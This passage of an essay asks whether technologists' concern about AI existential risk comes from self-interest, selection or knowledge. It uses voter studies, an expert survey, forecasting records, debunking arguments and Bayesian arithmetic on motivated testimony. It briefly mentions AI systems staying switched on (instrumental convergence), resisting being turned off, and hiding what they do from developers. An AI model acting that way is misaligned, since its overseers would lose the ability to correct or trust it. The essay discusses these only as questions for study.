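Researchers could use the same method on AI company staff who say that AI may end the world within ten years, by checking whether they still pay into a pension. Pension contributions would be good evidence of whether they mean it but, like houses, little evidence of why they believe it.

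### Voters

Political science gives the best reason to think that interests don't matter very much. Researchers such as David Sears and Carolyn Funk have found that material self-interest usually predicts political attitudes only weakly. For example, lacking health insurance tends to be a weak predictor of support for public healthcare, and being a parent tends to be a weak predictor of support for school spending. A 2008 book on American voters, quoted in ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*, reports a scholarly consensus that self-interest "is not a major determinant of issue attitudes or voting choices".

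The psychologist Dale Miller argues that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. If he is right, we should be suspicious when it feels natural to explain an opponent's view by his salary. This applies both to critics who think programmers worry about AI because it makes them important and to worriers who think investors dismiss the risk because of their portfolios.

These findings may be compatible with the experiments, which mostly involved students making decisions that affected them directly. The survey respondents were ordinary citizens answering questions about public policy. One explanation is that public questions make people think about their values and loyalties, while private ones make them think about what they will get. AI risk is a public question for most programmers, because their pay next month will be the same whatever they conclude. It is a private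 question as well for an Anthropic employee wondering whether the company should slow down, so we should expect her interests to influence her answer more.

In a study summarised on adambrown.info, Chong, Citrin and Conley surveyed Americans by telephone about Social Security reform and other policies. They argue that people follow their self-interest more when they have a clear stake in a policy, or when somebody has just prompted them to think about that stake. People rely more on their values when they have less at stake, or when they are prompted to think about society as a whole.

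Other researchers reject the consensus altogether. *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* argues that self-interest shapes our opinions more than we admit, and its writers say in the ProSocial World article that they "disagree sharply" with the consensus. Some political scientists have argued that the effect of self-interest only appeared to shrink after the 1950s, because scholars began defining it more narrowly. Those scholars stopped counting the interests of a person's group and treated ordinary demographic differences as impossible to interpret.

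This dispute over definitions affects how much we can learn about AI from this research. The surveys give us some reason to doubt that technologists worry about AI because it benefits their incomes. But a definition of self-interest as money in the near future leaves out meaning and status, and the surveys give us much less reason to doubt those motives. Wanting a policy also differs from believing a fact. A voter can support a tax that would cost her money without being wrong about anything, but a technologist who puts the risk at 10% has made an estimate that may be too high or too low.

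### What AI experts know and believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or postgraduate experience of machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 18 worked in industry, and 10 were AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average agreement with the statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
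|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers stand out in every row, as all three explanations predict. They earn their living from the problem, they probably chose the work because they were already worried, and they know the subject better than most. There were also only ten of them, far too few to represent a profession, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge that funded the survey.

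Engineers and researchers in industry were, if anything, slightly more inclined than academics to think the risks overstated. If technologists worried because the cause makes their skills decisive, we might expect this group to be among the most worried. Again, each explanation can account for the result. Industry staff may be protecting their jobs, people who fear AI may avoid building it, or people who work with AI products every day may have learned how often they fail. With 18 people, the difference may also be due to chance.

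Field mainly wanted to know whether experts dismiss the risk because they haven't studied it. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this idea at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated or that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI.

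Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, and suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but his figures show a weaker link. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The strongest correlation he found between familiarity and these beliefs, −0.30 for the statement about turning AIs off, accounts for 9%. Most of the experts (77%) thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and knowing about instrumental convergence had no clear relationship with this view.

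Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether knowledge causes worry. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who worry are also more likely to read about it, and safety researchers are paid to. Some knowledge also went with less worry in the survey. Experts who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced statistical tool, were somewhat more likely to say that human-level AI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28).

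One part of the survey could in principle show cause and effect, because Field randomly gave each expert one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote a widely read 2024 report predicting very fast AI progress. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance, and it made little difference which text people had read. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. But the experts read for only a few minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

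Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, so the sample may lean towards those who find the subject interesting. That would inflate the 77%. It would affect comparisons within the sample less, unless worried and unworried experts had different reasons for replying.

### People with nothing to gain

The public is a rough control group. A nurse or bus driver doesn't become more employable, keep a technology salary, or win the admiration of effective altruists by worrying about AI. Yet half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in the Pew survey that Axios reported in 2026. Evidently, people can worry about AI without getting any of the benefits that critics say make technologists worry.

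We can't conclude that technologists worry for the same reasons as everybody else. Pew asked about AI in general, so the answers include concern about jobs, schools and deepfakes. The public also has its own interests. Someone who expects AI to replace her has good reason to dislike it, which may make frightening stories about it easier for her to believe. The public has also been hearing from worried technologists for years, so even if the technologists' belief began in self-interest, it could have spread to people who gain nothing from it.

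It would be fairer to ask technologists and other people the same question about extinction, then compare those who had followed the subject equally closely. If equally informed accountants were as worried as programmers, there would be little difference for the critics to explain. If programmers were much more worried, the difference could come from self-interest, selection, or their experience of how software goes wrong.

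### The forecasting record

Matthews gives counterexamples to the idea that believers in AI risk overestimate AI progress because they want AI to be powerful, which would make their cause important. Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford both come from effective altruism and the circles around it that worry about AI. At the end of 2024 they made predictions about AI in 2025, which Matthews says turned out "very, very accurate". Their main mistake was greatly underestimating AI companies' revenue.

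Aschenbrenner's report projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. When Matthews wrote in April 2026, the total looked likely to reach $650–700 billion, which would make the projection 20% to 26% too low.

A wish for AI to matter does not easily explain these errors. A wish for AI to slow down, which frightened people presumably have, could explain them, but so could ordinary caution. Forecasters risk looking foolish if they predict something that sounds absurd, so they may shade their numbers towards what other people expect. Matthews says Cotra and Wildeford were still much closer to the truth than everyone else, so whatever made their forecasts too low apparently affected others more.

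Three forecasters aren't many, though, and Matthews chose them after the results were in. He already trusted Cotra and Wildeford, and Cotra has worked for the funder that now employs him. He does mention a less flattering example, the Extropians, earlier technology enthusiasts whose speculation about the future was badly wrong in places. We tend to hear about the people who turned out to be right. A proper test would collect every forecast that worriers and doubters recorded before a certain date, then check whether each group's errors leaned in the direction you'd expect from its motives.

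Suppose the worriers passed that test. It would still leave their estimates of the danger unproven, because the chance of a catastrophe depends on two separate judgements:

P(catastrophe) = P(very powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if AI is very powerful)

Suppose two forecasters both correctly put the chance that powerful AI is built at 80%, but one thinks it would then have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 50%. Their estimates of the overall risk are 0.8% and 40%, yet they could have identical track records in forecasting revenue, investment and what AI can do. Yudkowsky and the founders of Mechanize, for example, agree that AI will become extremely capable but disagree about what happens next.

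A good record on progress still shows that a forecaster can resist wishful thinking on one subject, and it removes a common reason for dismissing the worriers, that the technology they feared would never arrive. But forecasters of revenue find out every year how they did and can correct their mistakes, while nobody gets that kind of feedback on extinction. Forecasts of how AI systems will behave would be more relevant. For example, someone could predict how often next year's models will hide what they are doing from their developers, and worriers and doubters ought to give different answers.

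### Following people from job to job

All the evidence about AI so far compares people at a single moment, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of self-interest from the effects of selection and knowledge. A better study would recruit people applying for jobs at AI safety charities, AI companies, and employers unrelated to AI, then ask them every year for several years how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

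The unsuccessful applicants would be as important as the successful ones. Somebody who narrowly missed a job at a safety charity probably had much the same views as somebody who narrowly got it, but a year later they have different salaries and colleagues. Comparing the two groups in the same year would also control for news, such as the release of a frightening new model, which should raise both groups' estimates of the risk.

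To separate the effect of interest from that of what people learn at work, the researchers would have to wait until some of the jobs ended. A person who leaves a safety charity loses the salary but keeps what she learned there. People who resign may have done so because they changed their minds, so the researchers would learn most from people whose jobs ended for another reason, such as a fellowship running out or a funder withdrawing. The table shows what each explanation predicts for somebody hired by a safety charity, compared with an applicant who narrowly missed being hired.

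| Explanation | When they apply | After a few years in the job | After the job ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Both already more worried than most people | Little difference between them | Little difference between them |
| Knowledge | Similar to each other | Estimates move apart, in either direction | Difference mostly remains |
| Interest | Similar to each other | The one who was hired becomes more worried | Difference shrinks |

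If self-interest shaped the beliefs of people hired by AI companies, the third column would show the opposite change, with less worry about AI or more confidence in the employer.

The last column would be the hardest to interpret, because friendships and reputations outlast a job, and a former employee may still have reasons to keep believing what her old colleagues believe. The researchers could ask how many of her friends work in the field and whether she hopes to return to it. They could also ask her privately what she believes, because someone applying to a safety charity has an obvious reason to sound worried.

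If interest affects beliefs about AI as much as it affected forecasts of wheat prices, the study would need a little over 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming that each person answered once. That is about twenty times as many safety researchers as Field surveyed. The field of AI safety is small, so a study of the charities would have to keep enrolling new staff for several years. Starting with the AI companies, which have thousands of employees, would be much easier if they agreed.

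## Whether a motive counts against a belief

If a study found that working for an AI safety charity makes people more worried about AI, we would learn something about the staff, but AI would be no less dangerous. Anyone who concluded from the study alone that the danger was small would be committing the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its origin instead of its content. A council would make the same mistake if it ignored every complaint about a new bus timetable because the complaints all came from property developers, who can recognize a bad timetable as well as anyone else.

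In the 1940s, the writer C. S. Lewis named a version of this mistake Bulverism, after an imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. When Bulver is five, he hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man". Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining why the opponent believes it.

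Lewis was complaining about Freudians, who traced beliefs to psychological complexes, and Marxists, who traced them to economic class. He asked whether all beliefs are tainted this way or only some. If all are, then so are Freudianism and Marxism. If only some are, we need a way to find out which, and we can't just pick the beliefs people would like to be true, because some of those must be true. Lewis imagined doing his accounts and concluding that he had a large balance at the bank. Someone who wanted to find out whether this was wishful thinking would have to redo the sum rather than study his psychology. His wishes might help to explain his answer only if it turned out to be wrong.

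Both sides of the AI dispute do what Lewis described. Matthews's 2015 remark about class position is an example, though elsewhere in the article he gave a reason to reject one of the believers' arguments. Yampolskiy assumed that well-informed people would accept the risk before listing the motives of those who don't.

But Lewis's rule, that we must show somebody is wrong before we ask why he holds the belief, only works for people who can check the sum themselves. Suppose the man who claims to have a large balance is asking for a loan and won't show anyone his accounts. He has a motive to exaggerate, and a lender who ignored such motives would soon go out of business. On AI risk, most of us are at least partly in the lender's position, because we can't fully check the arguments ourselves.

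### Debunking arguments

A more careful critic argues that technologists have less reason for confidence than they think, because the cause of their belief has no connection with whether it is true. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, and it doesn't assume that the technologists are wrong.

Many beliefs have causes that also justify them. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Somebody who says "you only believe in AI risk because you're a programmer" is pointing to a cause that doesn't seem to justify the belief.

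It can be unsettling to find such a cause behind one of your own beliefs. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted it, apparently because he had gone to Oxford, and that is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

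Against technologists, the argument needs three premises:

- Technologists believe in AI risk because the belief benefits them.
- Whether the belief benefits them has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.
- People who learn that something with no bearing on the truth produced their belief should become less confident in it.

Critics have good evidence that technologists benefit from believing AI is risky, but much less evidence that the benefits caused the belief. Some technologists were worried before there was much to gain, and in experiments people's interests have usually shifted their beliefs without determining them. A benefit can also be one cause among several. If it raised a programmer's estimate of the risk from 8% to 10%, the critics' argument applies only to the two added percentage points.

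A programmer's salary doesn't make AI dangerous, but what people gain from a belief can bear on whether it is true when the reward depends on being right. Software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws, which gives them an interest in believing that the software is flawed. But the companies pay only for real flaws, so this interest makes people search harder without making their reports less accurate. AI safety charities don't work like this, because their donors can't check whether a catastrophe was really coming.

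A more serious problem is that critics tend to shift from how the belief benefits someone to what she does for a living. Being a technologist may give her a reason to want AI risk to matter, but it also gives her knowledge of computers. Wiblin argued in 2015 that the first people to notice a danger from a new technology would naturally be experts in it or in a neighbouring field, and he was willing to bet that the first warnings about nuclear weapons came from people close to the relevant physics. Nobody else could have known about the danger or assessed the arguments. A critic who dismisses the belief because the believer is a technologist may therefore be dismissing it largely because she knows about the subject.

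The remaining premise, about when people should become less confident, is too broad as it stands. Vavova points out that influences like Cohen's are everywhere. Where people grew up affects what they believe about God, morality and presidential candidates, and if every such influence undermined a belief, hardly any beliefs would survive, including the critic's. At the other extreme, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could simply count herself lucky that her upbringing had led her to it.

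#### The pet therapy experiment

Vavova shows what is wrong with Dworkin's answer with an imaginary experiment. You watch a short video, then read some data about whether pets help chronically ill elderly people. The data convince you, and you go home with a puppy for your grandmother. You then learn by email that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues meant to make them read the data in a particular way, and that all of them reached the conclusion the cues suggested. The experimenters won't tell you which video you saw.

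It would be ridiculous to reply that pet therapy works, that you believe it works, and that you therefore saw the ordinary video. That argument relies on your reading of the data, which the email has given you reason to doubt. The experimenter knows that somebody could in theory have tampered with her mind too, but she has no evidence of it, whereas you have a 50% chance of being in the affected group.

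Vavova concludes that we should revise a belief to the extent that we have good reason to think we are mistaken. That reason can't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments that led us to it. How much we should revise depends on how likely it is that something influenced us and how harmful the influence was. A participant who learned there was a 70% chance that she had seen the cues should worry more than one who learned the chance was 30%.

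White objected that if we always needed independent proof of our own reliability, we would end up doubting everything, because we can't step outside all our beliefs at once. Vavova agrees that such a rule would be unworkable. Her own rule applies only when we have positive evidence of error, so a person without such evidence doesn't have to prove their reliability.

They also disagree about why cases like Cohen's are troubling. White thinks the disagreement itself should bother Cohen, since equally clever people at Harvard rejected his view, or would have. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everybody, nobody would disagree, but they would all still be wrong to trust their beliefs. Her reply matters for AI because disagreement between two sides can't expose a bias they share, and Yudkowsky and the founders of Mechanize may all be biased towards thinking AI important.

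#### What a worried programmer should do

A worried programmer knows that people's interests affect their beliefs to some extent and that she has an interest, though she has no email putting her chance of being biased at 50%. By Vavova's standard, she should probably be a little less confident. She can't avoid this by saying that the arguments for AI risk convinced her and just happened to be flattering too. But if she was already worried when the belief brought her only teasing, that would be a good reason, independent of those arguments, to think that her interest didn't produce the belief.

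But she may not know which way to correct. Her job on a safety team could make her too worried, while her shares in the company make her too relaxed. Vavova accepts that people sometimes learn that something has distorted their judgment but can't tell how, and so can't correct for it.

Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, suggests that when it isn't clear whether an influence undermines a belief, discovering the influence gives a person reason to investigate whether it does, even if it doesn't yet give her reason to drop the belief. The programmer might, for example, ask someone without the same interests at stake to go through her estimates.

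Even a completely successful debunking argument only takes away support for the belief. The participant with the puppy might learn that she did see the hidden cues, but pets could still be good for her grandmother. She would be back where she was before she read the data, with no idea whether they are.

### Someone's word and someone's argument

In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky imagines that Arthur hears two surprising claims about rocks. Arthur thinks the claim from Barry, a famous geologist, is 90% likely to be true, and the claim from Charles, a fourteen-year-old delinquent who has occasional psychotic episodes, is 10% likely. Neither speaker gives reasons, so Arthur is right to consider who they are.

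Yudkowsky then imagines David, who makes a surprising claim about physics and explains it in detail with references, and Ernie, whose explanation requires several leaps of faith. Arthur can now examine their arguments, and the better he understands them, the less he can learn from the speakers' credentials.

A technologist's motives, like her credentials, matter when readers have to take her word for something. If she says that AI could kill everyone and gives no reasons, her salary and her wish to feel important both affect how much weight her claim deserves. But if she gives an argument and readers can check every step, neither her motives nor her credentials affect how strong it is.

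In practice a reader can seldom check every step. If a writer estimates the risk by multiplying six probabilities, readers can check the multiplication, but a figure of 60% for one of the steps may be only her judgement. Readers who accept that part of the argument are taking her word for it. They also can't see the evidence she left out. The consultant who analysed a medical device in the 1990s got his biased article past a journal's reviewers because each of his choices looked reasonable. If the reviewers had thought harder about who was paying him, they would still have had to find the problems, but they would have known to look at his choices of numbers and methods.

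### How much a motive should change an estimate

Simple probabilities can show how far a motive reduces the weight of someone's word. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose a reader who knows little about AI starts with a 10% chance that the risk is serious, or odds of 1 to 9. She then hears that technologists are concerned. If they would have an 80% chance of being concerned when the risk is serious and a 20% chance when it isn't, their concern is four times as likely if the risk is serious. She should multiply her odds by four, which gives 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13 or about 31%.

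Then she learns about the technologists' motives. Suppose that half the time, these motives would make technologists concerned whatever the facts were, and the other half, technologists respond to the evidence as before. Their chance of being concerned is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% if the risk is serious, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% if it isn't. Concern is only 1.5 times as likely when the risk is serious, so her odds become 1.5 to 9, or about a 14% chance that the risk is serious.

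The critics are right that this makes a big difference. A reader who had trusted the technologists completely should cut her estimate by more than half, to 14%, when she learns about their motives. But that is still higher than the 10% she started with. Even if the motives were strong enough to guarantee concern whether or not the risk was real, the concern would not be evidence either way, and her estimate would only fall back to 10%.

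To go below 10%, she would need either some reason to think that technologists are *less* likely to be concerned when the danger is real, or evidence that their arguments are weak. If a reference letter from a friend of the applicant praises only his punctuality, an employer may reasonably infer that there wasn't much else to praise. Similarly, if highly motivated people had spent twenty years on the case for AI risk and produced only weak arguments, this would be evidence that no good ones exist. But she would have to examine the arguments to know whether they are weak.

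#### Adding the people who dismiss the risk

Technologists who dismiss the danger have motives too. Suppose their motives are just as strong and neither group has influenced the other. By the same reasoning, dismissal is 60% likely if the risk is serious and 90% likely if it isn't, a ratio of 1 to 1.5. This exactly cancels the motivated concern, so the reader's estimate returns to 10%.

The doubters' motives might be weaker, though. If those motives would lead them to dismiss the risk regardless of the facts only about one time in eleven, the ratio is 1:3. Her odds then fall from 1.5:9 to 0.5:9, a probability of about 5%.

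| What the reader has heard | Her odds are multiplied by | Chance that the risk is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 10% |
| Concern from people with no motive for it | 4 | 31% |
| Concern from people with strong motives for it | 1.5 | 14% |
| Motivated concern and equally motivated dismissal | 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1 | 10% |
| Motivated concern and much less motivated dismissal | 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 | 5% |

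Listing reasons why somebody might want to dismiss AI risk is therefore not enough to support the symmetry reply. Opposing motives cancel only if they are equally strong and both groups are equally good at judging the evidence. If the people who dismiss the risk have the stronger motives, the reader's estimate should end up above 10%.

The assumption of independence matters even more. If ten worried technologists had reached their views separately, each could multiply her odds by 1.5, even after she had discounted them heavily for their motives. Together they would multiply her odds by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, raising her estimate from 10% to more than 86%. But if nine of them had picked up the idea from the tenth, all ten should count as no more than one, and her estimate should rise only to 14%. Matthews's complaint that the computer science majors had convinced each other may therefore weaken their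 testimony more than his complaint about their interests does. The same reasoning applies to doubters who all repeat the same essay.

### Readers who can't check the argument

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks how a layperson can decide which of two supposed experts to trust. *Expertise and public policy*, the Parliament of Australia's guide for policymakers, describes this as judging *who* to believe when you can't judge *what* to believe. It recommends asking whether you can make sense of the arguments, which experts seem more credible, which side more experts agree with, whether anyone has relevant interests or biases, and what their track records are.

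Interests are only one item on that list, and the whole list gives mixed results for AI risk. Many AI researchers see at least some chance of a catastrophe, but we don't know how many reached that view independently. Some prominent people who worry about AI risk have forecast AI's progress well, but that is weak evidence that they are right about the danger. A layperson may also need some expertise to use these tests. To judge a track record, for instance, she has to know which predictions were difficult.

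Much advice about choosing experts assumes that at least one of them is disinterested. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do if every expert might be biased, or if we can't tell which ones are, and he suspects that this is usually the case. It certainly seems to be the case with AI.

A layperson who has only people's motives to go on should probably stay close to her original view. But she usually has more to go on than that. Even if she can't judge whether training could give an AI goals that nobody intended, she can often tell whether a writer has answered an objection or changed the subject.

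### Dismissing everybody

Wiblin thought distrusting technologists because of their profession led to an absurd result. He asked readers to imagine that computer scientists were calm about AI and that chefs, musicians and magazine copy editors were worried. These people would have no self-serving reason to worry, yet hardly anyone would find them more persuasive than computer scientists. If a critic rejects experts because they are biased and everybody else because they don't know enough, nobody's judgement can change his mind.

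The arithmetic supports him about the chefs. Chefs have no motive to exaggerate, but they also have no special way of finding out whether AI is dangerous, so their worry is weak evidence. Suppose they are 22% likely to worry if the risk is serious and 20% likely if it isn't. Their worry would raise the reader's estimate from 10% to only about 11%, which is less than she gets from the heavily biased technologists.

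Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar argument on the website for their 2025 book. They write that someone who considers only the people making a claim can find a reason to dismiss any source: academics are out of touch, companies want hype, charities want donations, and hobbyists don't know what they are talking about. His beliefs will then depend on which groups he chooses to dismiss, and no argument can correct him if he is wrong. They add that even the most biased person may be telling the truth when he says it is raining.

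They apply this to their opponents as well. They say that their book never tells readers to ignore an argument because the person making it works at an AI company, and that it criticises the companies' plans on their merits.

Even so, on the same page they explain what they stand to gain. MIRI pays their salaries, and the book might bring it more donations. The whole advance went on publicity, and the royalties go to MIRI to repay its costs. If the book does extremely well, their contract eventually gives them a share of the profits, but they don't expect this to happen. They were answering a reader's question about conflicts of interest, and they wouldn't have needed to answer it so fully if readers could learn nothing from motives.

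Wiblin's argument and theirs work against someone who rejects a source completely as soon as he finds a motive. Critics don't have to go that far, and they can also look for experts with no stake in the answer, though these are hard to find in AI.

### Discounting everyone by degree

A critic's best answer is that he dismisses nobody. He gives people's word less weight the stronger their motives are, and gives the most weight to people who speak against their own interests. His view can still change, because he gives some weight even to people with strong motives.

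According to *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, textbooks traditionally treated attacks on a speaker's credibility as fallacies, but more and more scholars who study reasoning now accept that such attacks can be reasonable. Some go further and argue that facts about a speaker are evidence in many situations. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* describes how people might combine three such facts: which way a source is biased, how strongly, and how much the source knows.

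Readers can sensibly trust people who speak against their interests, because their bias pushes them the other way. In the worked example, the technologists' motives made them concerned half the time. Suppose instead that an AI company employee's motives make her dismiss the danger half the time, whatever the facts. Her chance of expressing concern is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% if the risk is serious and 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% if it isn't. Her concern is still four times more likely when the risk is serious, so it raises the reader's estimate to 31%, exactly as if she had no motives. Her bias would weaken the evidence only if she dismissed the danger. Similarly, a safety researcher who announces that the danger is smaller than she used to think deserves close to full weight if her job and friendships depend on the opposite view.

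Applying this to real people is harder, because we have to know what their interests are. Kokotajlo thought he was risking about $2 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, and this makes his warning more credible. But someone who leaves a famous company and warns about AI may also gain attention and admiration from others who are worried. If we count only the money, we will trust such a person too much, but we will never trust them if we always find another hidden reward to suspect.

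We also hear about these people because reporters look for employees who resign in protest. Among thousands of staff, a few would probably do so even if the danger were imaginary. The calculation above applies to an employee we chose before knowing whether she would resign. When we hear about her only because she resigned, her resignation is weaker evidence.

A motive is a reason to give someone's claims less weight, not to dismiss them. Critics can therefore tell readers to rely less on what technologists say about AI risk, but they can't conclude from the motive that the risk is low. They also have to discount reassurances from investors and AI companies, and they should be willing to say roughly how much weight they give each group.

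### Motives that could explain either view

One member of effective altruism's main forum objected to a claim that AI risk experts' jobs and status depend on the risk being high, saying that this kind of explanation is too easy to adapt to other targets. He argued that anyone can reverse it, since AI developers benefit from playing the danger down, and that it would work equally well against people who warn of nuclear war or climate change.

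Lewis had noticed the same thing about religion. Critics of Christianity said that comfortable clergymen had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in heaven. Lewis answered that modern people have every reason to hope that there is no judgement after death. He thought that people could trade such accusations all day without getting any closer to knowing whether Christianity was true.

These stories may still explain something, though the objection is right that they can't settle the question. Opposite interests can bias people in opposite directions. In the lawsuit experiment, students playing plaintiffs expected higher awards than students playing defendants, and self-interest is a reasonable explanation for both expectations. The researchers knew each student's role before she made her guess, so they could predict whether she would guess high or low.

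A person's motives don't explain her belief if a critic could also have used them to explain the opposite belief. Suppose an engineer at Anthropic is worried about AI, and a critic says that worrying makes her feel important. If she hadn't been worried, he would have said that she was protecting her shares. Either could be true, but he couldn't have predicted her opinion from her motives.

Her opinion would still be weaker evidence than a disinterested expert's, which the forum member's objection overlooks. Suppose that half the time her opinion comes from her motives, and that these are equally likely to push her either way. The chance that she is worried would then be 65% if the risk is serious and 35% if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.9 instead of 4, so her concern raises the reader's estimate from 10% to about 17%. Motives that work in both directions make her opinion less informative,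 even though we can't tell from them which way to correct it.

The comparison with climate change is harder for critics to answer. Climate scientists also get grants and attention from a frightening problem, but few people who dismiss AI researchers' warnings for that reason would dismiss global warming too. Critics can reasonably reply that climate scientists have thermometer readings and ice measurements, which don't depend on anyone's career. There is much less evidence of that kind about human extinction from AI, so motives should matter more there. But critics who say this concede that enough evidence outweighs motive, so they should change their minds about AI if the evidence of danger improves.

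He can also make his explanation harder to vary by committing to a prediction before he sees the survey results. If he thinks owning shares in AI companies makes people complacent, he should predict that employees' worry will fall as their shares rise in value. If he thinks a wish to feel important matters more, he should say which employees it will affect and by how much. He would then have to accept that he was wrong if the results contradicted his prediction.
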